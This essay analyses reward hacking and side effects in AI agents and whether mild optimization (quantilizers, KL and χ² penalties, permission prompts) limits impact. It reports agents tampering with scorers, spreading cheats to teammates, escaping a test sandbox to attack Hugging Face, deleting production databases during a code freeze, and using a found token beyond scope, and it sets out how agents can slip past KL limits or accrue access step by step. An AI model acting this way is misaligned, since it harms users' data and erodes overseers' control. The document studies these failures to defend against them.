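In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a broader test, the reward hacking benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 20 models, the benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

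| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small gaps in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large gaps do matter, and they complicate the finding that stronger models cheat more, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, took the seven best places. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so they don't show a trend, but a capable agent evidently doesn't have to cheat often. We also can't tell from the results whether the low rates come from milder search or from training that discourages cheating directly. However, *The State of Reward Hacking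 in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a MIRI report from September, finds that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable ones do it in more sophisticated ways.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Some of this cheating has obvious side effects. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Faisal also describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A working limit on impact should have penalized both, so the headline rates can't be used to estimate how much cheating an impact limit would miss.

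In reports from everyday use, visible damage is the more common complaint. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, sorted by a language model. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of the incidents, sycophancy in 9.1%, reward hacking in 6.0% and test tampering in 1.2%. The reports are unverified, and users are much more likely to notice a missing folder than an answer written to please them.

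Cheating that changes only the submitted work can also have later effects if other agents see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any of their teammates' work was on record. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. An impact measure could in principle count this spread, but not if it exempts all effects of submitting the work.

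Whether milder optimization would reduce such cheating depends on how the cheats score. Suppose 1,000 human programmers attempt an impossible task, and the only ten who pass have cheated. A quantilizer based on their work cheats 10% of the time with q = 0.1 and every time with q = 0.01. On an ordinary task, where another 600 pass honestly, the cheats score the same as the honest solutions, and either quantilizer picks a cheat only about 1.6% of the time. But if the designers subtract a penalty for every line changed, the ten short cheats rank highest, and the quantilizer with q = 0.01 again cheats every time.

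## What goes wrong when an agent optimizes mildly but its impact is not limited?

A mildly optimizing agent can still do great damage if one of the easy plans is damaging, because it judges whether a plan is "good enough" only by how well the plan does the task.

Taylor and colleagues describe a satisficer that needs only a 99.9% chance of making 1,234,567 paperclips, but may settle on making as many as physically possible. A modest plan would also meet its goal. Suppose one paperclip in a million is faulty. If the agent makes exactly 1,234,567, the chance that all of them are good is only about 29%, which is too low. With six spares, the chance of having enough good ones is 99.97%, so the agent could make 1,234,573 paperclips and stop.

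The agent may well consider the unlimited plan first, though, because it is simpler. It needs no count, no estimate of the fault rate and no rule for when to stop. Requiring the agent to be more certain of success doesn't help either. If there is a 0.2% chance that the counting machine is badly wrong, the plan with six spares no longer reaches 99.9%, but the unlimited plan still might.

The risk also adds up over many tasks. Suppose the agent picks at random among the passing plans, and 3% of those plans are drastic. Over 100 tasks, the chance that it picks at least one drastic plan is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. A quantilizer would do better only if its base distribution made such plans rare.

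### Careless plans are often the easy ones

Careful plans take extra work because the agent has to find out what to leave alone. In one example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, a backup called .env.old, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. Three of the four agent products in the example destroyed the credentials.

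Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the user hasn't authorized it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as a folder of keys. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios, all with harmless requests that an agent can complete without overstepping. They recorded about 7,500 runs with four products and six models, and used a program to check the records for overeager actions. The average rate was 10.8%. People rechecked 50 of the runs and found that the program had missed no overeager ones, but about a quarter of those it had flagged were false alarms, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

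The researchers also removed the prompt's statement of what the user had authorized. On 76 paired scenarios, this raised Claude Code's overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, by 17.2 percentage points with MiniMax M2.7, and by 11.9 points with Sonnet 4.6. The usual effect is probably smaller, because the researchers had picked these scenarios by hand. When they varied four other features of the scenarios at the same time, the effect on GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points.

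A statement of scope is a crude limit on impact, and agents evidently respect such limits fairly well when someone writes them down.

Office agents overstep in similar ways. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized, and a program compared the list with what the agent did. Eleven models, all older than GPT-6, attempted every task once. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of successful ones. The second figure is inflated because the benchmark includes ambiguous requests with no goal, so every run on them counts as a success. Without these tasks, it is 4.1%.

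Most of the unauthorized changes were mundane. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage also comments on an internal ticket, or an agent asked to move a meeting sends new invitations to outside partners. Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. If a user asks an agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" and there are two with that subject, the agent should ask which one the user means. Guessing is easier, though, and it looks like success. The models had been instructed to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks.

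Agents that were good at the task still made unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made such changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek in 23.9%. The benchmark is strict, since some users would welcome the extra comment on the ticket. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, the overall rate of unauthorized changes is 7.6%.

### Two deleted databases

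In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was nine days into an experiment with the coding platform Replit when he found that its agent had deleted a live company database. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent did this during a freeze on all code changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand.

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that a single call to the company's cloud provider wiped the database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and used an access token it had found, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production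 database in 9 seconds.”* PocketOS eventually got the data back. The Verge cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

Neither agent was designed to be a mild optimizer, and nobody measured how hard either one searched. The two cases became news because the damage was large, so we can't use them to estimate how often damage like this happens. But they show that a very damaging act can be easy, and a rule to stop searching once the agent has a workable plan wouldn't prevent such an act.

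### Does more effort mean more damage?

Marklund and colleagues argue that catastrophe comes from an agent's competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If it acted at random, it would cause small problems at most, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. A superintelligent agent whose reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated tests is far more dangerous. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces the outage count, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

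This argument assumes that some barrier keeps an unskilled agent from the grid, but no barrier kept the agent at PocketOS from the database. Loosening a threshold is also a simple idea, and a mild optimizer might come across it early as a way to reduce outages. Still, one company's lost database is far less harm than what Marklund and colleagues mean by catastrophe, and harm on that scale probably does take more competence.

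If hard search were the main cause of side effects, agents that reason for longer should cause more of them. Several studies from 2026 varied how much effort a model puts into reasoning before it acts, a setting developers control. Xu and Wu (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*. They gave GPT-5.6 fourteen office tasks, each with a target it could reach only by using a forbidden tool. The agent never used the tool in 840 runs, half at low effort and half at the maximum.

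That is reassuring about these tasks but is little evidence about the effect of effort. There were no violations at low effort, so the test couldn't show whether more effort makes an agent more careful. Even at maximum effort, the model typically reasoned for fewer than 500 tokens, so it hardly searched. Only 30 runs included a message telling the agent, while it could still use the forbidden tool, that the tool would count towards the target, and 28 of those runs were at maximum effort. The prompt also spelled out the rules, which may have reduced violations, as the statement of scope did for coding agents.

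Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested something closer to a side effect. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, a difference that isn't statistically significant. In the main experiment, also at extra-high effort, it left the code alone in 60.5% of cases, so chance could explain the whole increase.

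The wording of the prompt mattered much more. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in only 36.5% of cases when told to edit it, but in 88.5% when told to check for the bug first and change nothing if the bug was gone. This second instruction also made it too passive. When an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly, it wrongly changed nothing in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3%.

Reasoning may help agents notice harm without stopping them from causing it. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks where finishing the job would hurt someone, such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. When asked to judge the tasks, models that reasoned first recommended stopping in 90–97% of the harmful ones and 9–15% of matching harmless ones. Without reasoning, the figures were 62–73% and 38–44%. But when the reasoning models carried out the tasks, they often wrote down the danger and then confirmed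 the booking anyway.

Other studies of effort measured behaviour that is only indirectly relevant. According to *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.4 file changes per run at low effort and 8.3 at extra-high effort. But it also inspected its changes after the last edit more often, in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at extra-high effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that agents at higher effort more often look up an existing fix instead of working one out, which has more to do with gaming the proxy than with side effects.

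One study suggests that milder optimization would prevent some unsafe behaviour. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove. Across 19,371 runs with eight models, nearly every agent that needed help had enough evidence to know it, usually within a few steps, but a third kept trying until they used up their budget. A tool for asking for help cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

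Reasoning effort is also an imperfect proxy for optimization pressure, because an agent can use the extra reasoning to work out what the user wants. A better test would run agents at several levels of effort in scenarios like those of Qu and colleagues, where agents do sometimes overstep. No study from 2026 appears to have done this.

### Holding everything else still

The formal argument for limiting impact comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a robot sacrifices every attribute that its proxy omits. They show that this loss disappears if the robot must keep the omitted attributes at their starting values, even when it optimizes the proxy as hard as it can.

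In their example of a system that recommends content, utility is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy is ad revenue plus engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the four start at 1, 5, 5 and 7.

| State | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
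| Maximizer, omitted attributes held still | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5 | 7 | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| Maximizer, no limit on impact | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| A plan that a satisficer might accept | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The last row is for a satisficer that accepts any proxy score of at least 7. It could accept the plan in the second row, which leaves people better off than at the start, but it could just as easily accept one that destroys diversity and well-being with almost no gain. People then end up with half the utility that the unrestricted maximizer leaves them, because the maximizer at least turns what it takes into something they want.

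The general proof is short. Write J for the attributes in the proxy and K for the omitted ones, and let the proxy be

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾),

where U is people's true utility and s_K⁽⁰⁾ are the starting values of the omitted attributes. If the robot never changes the omitted attributes, the proxy equals the true utility in every state that the robot can reach. Any gain in the proxy is therefore an equal gain in utility.

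Since the proof is a simple substitution, the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. It assumes that utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and that people can change the world only through the robot. For this part of the paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that utility is concave, so extra gains tend to matter less, and that the resource constraint is convex.

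The proxy must also give the right weights to the attributes it includes. If the designers mistakenly count ad revenue ten times as much as engagement, even a maximizer that keeps diversity and well-being fixed lowers utility from 18 to 17.6. Without that limit, utility falls much further, to 10.9.

The most demanding assumption is that the robot can keep every omitted attribute exactly constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that avoiding impact on a large, unknown set of attributes is fundamentally difficult, and they expect it to remain hard to do robustly. If some attributes change by themselves, the agent has to interfere to keep them constant, as when it takes a customer's sushi off the conveyor belt.

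### Permission prompts as a limit on impact

Many agent products use a cruder limit, the permission prompt, which stops the agent before certain actions until a person approves. It works like an impact measure with only two values, since an action either needs approval or doesn't. Permission prompts also easily handle effects that people want, which are a problem for impact formulas, because a user who wants a file deleted can approve the deletion.

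Designers who use such prompts have to decide which actions need one. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts an agent's tools by their effects. Some only compute or read, some make changes that the agent can correct later, and some are destructive, meaning that they delete data, reach other people or move money. Sending an email counts as destructive because the agent can't undo it once the recipients have read it. The agent has to propose any destructive action and wait for the user to agree before taking it.

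Instructing a model to confirm before deleting or sending anything wasn't enough. The small open model Qwen3-4B had this instruction in the main test but still made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation. Further training taught models to confirm when using the tools they had practised on, but this carried over only partly to new tools.

Designers can instead build the prompt into the software that runs the model. Qu and colleagues compared four such frameworks using the same three models. OpenHands asks before continuing, while the other three are more permissive by default.

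| Framework | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The models' overeager rates range from 5.4% to 27.7% in the permissive frameworks and from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands. The restraint didn't visibly reduce the number of tasks completed, although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. The frameworks differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

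Asking had a clearer downside in the office tasks. In a test on 115 of them, *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that a policy of confirming before acting cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% for three models, but also lowered the share of goals they reached by 13–17 percentage points.

Some evidence from everyday use points the same way. In mid-2026, several developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files, and one lost a production database. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that all these deletions happened in the mode that gives the agent full access, not in the modes that confine it or require approval. This evidence is weak because it comes from a personal blog and nobody knows how many people use each mode.

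Removing an agent's access is stricter than giving it an instruction. Replit's agent had ignored a code freeze, which was only an instruction. After the deletion, Replit began separating its agent's development databases from those that serve customers. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that such a deletion "should never be possible".

These limits cover much less than low impact was supposed to. A label on a tool can be too coarse, because a tool that runs any command can both list files and delete them. Qu and colleagues therefore make some labels depend on the details of an action, so pushing code to a project's main branch needs explicit permission but pushing to a side branch doesn't. Designers also have to know which actions are dangerous. At PocketOS, nobody had realized that the token the agent found could delete the database.

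## Can a limit on optimization serve as a limit on impact?

A limit on optimization can partly serve as a limit on impact. A quantilizer's expected impact is at most a fixed multiple of the expected impact of its base distribution, and designers get this guarantee without defining impact. But the guarantee offers little protection if the base distribution is dangerous, and it weakens rapidly when the agent quantilizes one step at a time. The more common KL penalty doesn't provide this guarantee.

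### The quantilizer bound applied to impact

The bound on a quantilizer's hidden costs holds for any cost that is never negative. Impact qualifies, because it is a distance between two courses of events. If c(a) is the impact of action a, then

expected impact of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected impact of the base distribution.

Suppose human painters' plans have an average impact of 0.01 on some scale. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that draws from these plans has an expected impact of at most 0.1. The same reasoning limits the chance of any particular accident. If one plan in 100,000 floods the street, the quantilizer will choose such a plan at most one time in 10,000.

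Side effects were part of the motivation for quantilizers from the start. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Human traders rarely cause crashes. An agent that picks at random from the best tenth of their strategies would cause crashes at most ten times as often as they do, even if nobody had defined a crash for it.

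This approach avoids several problems with impact penalties. The bound holds for every measure of impact, so the agent has no particular formula to exploit. Designers don't have to choose a baseline, and the agent has no reason to hide the pink car from its owner, because a smaller impact wouldn't raise its score.

For the same reason, the quantilizer has no incentive to do less damage than people do. If painters usually pour leftover paint down the drain, it probably will too. The bound also applies to each job separately, so an agent that paints a thousand times as many cars as the human painters did could have 10,000 times their total impact.

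The guarantee holds only if the agent draws its action at random. Carey shows that a strategy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action whose base probability is zero. When actions are continuous, as steering angles are, every exact angle has a base probability of zero. An agent that always picks the angle with the best mix of reward and resemblance to human driving therefore has no guarantee, however heavily it weights resemblance.

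### A base distribution that is already dangerous

Suppose that 5% of the plans in the base distribution are drastic and that all of them score in the top tenth. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 10% of plans, and half of those are drastic. The bound still holds, since 50% is ten times 5%, but a bound that allows a 50% chance of a drastic plan is no use as a safety guarantee. If the drastic plans score highest of all, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 always picks one.

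The better drastic plans score, the more the risk rises. If they score no better than other plans, they still make up about 5% of the quantilizer's choices. The risk is greatest when drastic plans score best, as with pink paint that copies itself, which makes at least one pink car almost certain.

To keep the chance of a drastic plan below 1% with q = 0.1, designers need a base distribution in which fewer than one plan in 1,000 is drastic. Current coding agents fall far short of that standard by one measure, since they overstepped their users' authorization in 10.8% of runs in the tests by Qu and colleagues. If designers used those agents as the base distribution, the bound for q = 0.1 would be 108%, so it would not limit the chance of a drastic plan.

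Checking the base distribution also takes work. Designers would have to inspect about 3,000 randomly drawn plans and find no drastic ones before they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is drastic. They would need at least a rough measure of impact to recognize a drastic plan, even though the agent doesn't need one.

### Many small steps

A quantilizer that draws a whole plan at random can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If it draws one step at a time instead, this factor applies to each step, and the factors multiply. With q = 0.5, a single step can become at most twice as likely, so a sequence of 20 steps can become up to 2^20 (about a million) times as likely.

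For example, suppose an agent has 20 opportunities to ask for slightly more access to a company's systems. People ask about half the time, and asking always helps a little with the task. A person would ask at all 20 opportunities about once in a million cases. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.5 keeps only the better-scoring half of the options each time, so it always asks and ends up with all the access, even though each request looks normal on its own.

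In theory, the solution is to rank and sample complete policies, as Carey does when applying the theorem to tasks with many steps, but designers then need a base distribution over complete policies. Alternatively, the agent could quantilize each step much more gently. To stay within a total factor of 10 over 20 steps, it would need q = 0.89 at each step, which means discarding only the worst 11% of actions.

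The same issue arises between tasks. If an agent quantilizes 100 tasks with q = 0.1 and the harms add up, its total expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. But some harms come only from a combination of tasks, as when each task supplies one part of a dangerous machine. For such a combination, the bound is 10^100 times the expected harm of the base distribution, which is too large to be useful.

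### Rare, extreme actions

Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. In their proof, the agent picks a very high reward threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average reward, however high t is. The KL penalty shrinks towards zero as t rises, because the agent changes its behaviour less and less often.

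The theorem is about reward, but the construction works for any heavy-tailed quantity, and impact is plausibly heavy-tailed. Suppose that base plans have an average impact of 1.5 units, and that one plan in 10^18 belongs to an extreme group with an average impact of 1.5 million. If an agent picks a plan from this group once in 100,000 tries, its expected impact rises from 1.5 to 16.5, even though its KL divergence from the base distribution is only about 0.0003. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a much larger divergence, 2.3, but its expected impact can't exceed 15.

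An agent would do this only if the extreme plans also raised its proxy reward, as manipulating a stock market might. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which an AI under a fixed KL cap can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. To raise its reward further, the AI makes the exploits more extreme and stays under the cap by exploiting the error less often or lowering the quality of its answers. When the reward is already large, lowering quality works better. If extreme exploits also have extreme effects, a tight KL cap would do little to prevent the worst of them.

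Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward can prevent this failure. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma2-2B, a small language model. After training on the raw reward, the model had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against its starting version. When the researchers passed the reward through an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1, the win rate was 70.8%. Clipping the reward to a range around its running average didn't help, perhaps because the ceiling could rise along with the average. Another language model judged the comparisons, so the results concern the quality of answers, not side effects.

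A ceiling on reward can also lead an agent to ignore large effects. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

### A base model that imitates people

Human behavior would be a safer base distribution than the behavior of today's coding agents for many tasks, but the base is usually a model trained to predict what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model doesn't keep an agent close to the people the model imitates.

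Part of the problem is that KL divergence isn't symmetric. Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The model still predicts people very well, and their divergence from it is only 0.001. An agent that takes the action one time in 1,000 matches the model perfectly, but its divergence from people is infinite.

More seriously, an agent can make such mistakes much more common. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every program that might have produced the behaviour it has seen, favouring shorter ones. For every program that predicts people well, there is a variant that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs and then maximizes the reward. No amount of data from before the event can be used to distinguish the two.

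If the variant needs 100 extra bits of code, the imitator gives it at least 2^−100 times the weight of the original. The KL divergence of an agent that waits for the event and then switches to maximizing the reward is therefore at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This limit does not grow with the number of actions, so over a million actions the divergence averages at most about 0.00007 nats per action, which would look like almost perfect imitation.

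More training data barely helps, because the agent needs a new event that is simple to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that such events become scarce extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

A quantilizer over whole policies handles this better than a KL limit does. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of exactly 2^−100, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it at most ten times as likely, which is still negligible. But a KL limit of 2.3 nats, which equals the quantilizer's divergence from the imitator, would let an agent switch about 3.5% of the time.

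The theorem describes an idealized imitator that nobody could build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive in tone. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation of up to 256 tokens.

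With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation was silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of them on the same strategy, with only moderate success.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to making something about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified Mixtral's transcripts above the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

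A teacher that stays silent is hardly a disaster. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. The theory assumes that behaviour close to the maximum reward is simple because it maximizes the reward, but silence is simple regardless of the reward. The experiment does show that an agent can use a small KL budget to make a lasting change to its behaviour. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the total budget, empty replies did not become less common with a budget of 10 nats, and became more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

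They also propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of human behaviour assigns to it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0%, 2% and 5%, the imitator uses 0%. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

As long as the true model of people is among the plausible ones, this imitator never makes an action more likely than people do. An agent within a given KL distance of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the people. Requests for help become rarer over time, but Cohen and colleagues say the continuing need for human oversight may be a drawback. They know of no practical way to build the imitator, so nobody has tested it.

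### Limiting actions or limiting where they lead

Designers also have to decide what should stay close to the base. A limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability an agent moves from some actions to others, would be worse than a KL limit. Cohen and colleagues show that the agent would move all the probability the limit allows to the actions that maximize its reward, even if people never take them. Wahi similarly argues that limiting how many words developers may change in a prompt doesn't limit the change in behaviour, because a single new line can have a large effect.

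In tasks with many steps, a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an agent that controls insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. Its proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. The agent gives slightly less insulin than its base policy does, so its individual decisions look almost the same, but over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

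Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often an agent reaches each state and which actions it takes there. They tested penalties in several simulated environments. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed, and an unrestricted agent stops cars on the entrance ramps so that traffic already on the highway can go faster. In the pandemic task, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In the gardening task, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato plant look watered.

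The table gives the true reward, which the agents couldn't see. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The χ² penalty is similar to KL. KL averages the logarithm of the factor by which the agent has changed a probability, while χ² averages the factor itself, minus 1.

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
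|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that unrestricted optimization caused. The kind of penalty mattered most in the glucose task. Limiting only actions left patients no better off than under the base policy, while the χ² penalty on both states and actions achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the same penalty achieved only about 11% of the corresponding improvement.

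These results are medians over five runs at the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Real designers wouldn't have that reward. The researchers also tested a chatbot, for which the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because each conversation has only one response. They expect the difference between the penalties to matter more as developers train agents that use tools or hold longer conversations.

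The action penalty in these tests averages the divergence over time, so many small departures can add up while the penalty stays small. Quantilizing step by step has this weakness, but if an agent quantilizes whole policies, no state becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so the limit covers states as well as actions.

KL divergence can stay small despite rare, extreme outcomes, even when applied to states, as Kwa and colleagues point out. χ² divergence grows much more in these cases. The agent that picks an extreme plan once in 100,000 tries has a KL divergence of about 0.0003 but a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

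Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee for χ². Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

When r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1, and χ² = 1.25, then the true gain is at least 0.41. If χ² rises to 4 and the other values stay the same, the bound is negative, so the agent could do worse than the base policy. The paper also proves that almost no penalty based only on actions can give a general guarantee of this kind.

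Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve on this bound by training the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same example, their bound guarantees a true gain of 0.5 instead of 0.41. In five environments, their agents had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' agents, which is unsurprising because they were trained for the worst case. They also had higher and steadier average rewards across a wide range of correlations.

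Neither bound applies if the agent reaches states that the base policy never visits. The correlation doesn't cover those states, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues also offer a version for designers who can describe the true reward as a weighted sum of known features. This version makes it easier to see which flaws in the proxy would do the most damage, but like many impact measures, it requires a list of what matters.

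A penalty on states is close to an impact measure. It compares the world the agent produces with the world the base policy would produce, whereas most impact measures compare it with a world in which the agent does nothing. It also penalizes welcome changes, such as keeping patients healthy when the base policy usually leaves them with poor glucose levels.

### A test on simulated robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured task success and safety violations separately for a model that controls a simulated robot arm. In 60 test cases, the arm had to move objects without breaking rules about how to grip them and without touching nearby obstacles or simulated human hands. The researchers ran each case ten times per setting.

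At each decision, the system sampled up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator called the verifier predicted the result of each one. The system then chose the sequence with the best score, which weighted safety and task progress equally. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. In some runs its object positions were wrong, and in others it underestimated or overestimated how strongly the arm would respond to commands.

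Without this selection, the robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of runs and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. Choosing the best of 75 with a faulty verifier changed these figures to 47.0% and 9.1% on average. With a perfect verifier, they were 49.8% and 4.5%.

Some cases were much worse than the average, although Khattar and colleagues chose them because they show the problem clearly. When the robot had to place a banana and the verifier underestimated the arm's response, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 50 raised the violation rate from 40% to 80%. The robot completed the task every time.

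They then tried soft best-of-N, which picks at random but favours higher scores. The results below are for 75 samples.

| Verifier's error | Safe completion, always picking the best | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, always picking the best | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
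| Wrong object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

With the first two errors, soft selection raised safe completion by 8 to 9 points over no selection. Making the choice much more random lost most of that gain. The useful middle setting differed between errors, and the researchers chose the table's settings after seeing the results. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so chance could explain the gap of about four points between soft selection and always picking the best.

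The theoretical bound is too loose to explain these results. The robot made up to 40 decisions per run, and choosing the best of 75 can make an action up to 75 times as likely, so a particular sequence of 40 decisions could become about 10^75 times as likely. Violations probably fell because the score itself counted predicted violations, which means the designers had in effect specified part of what they wanted the robot to avoid.

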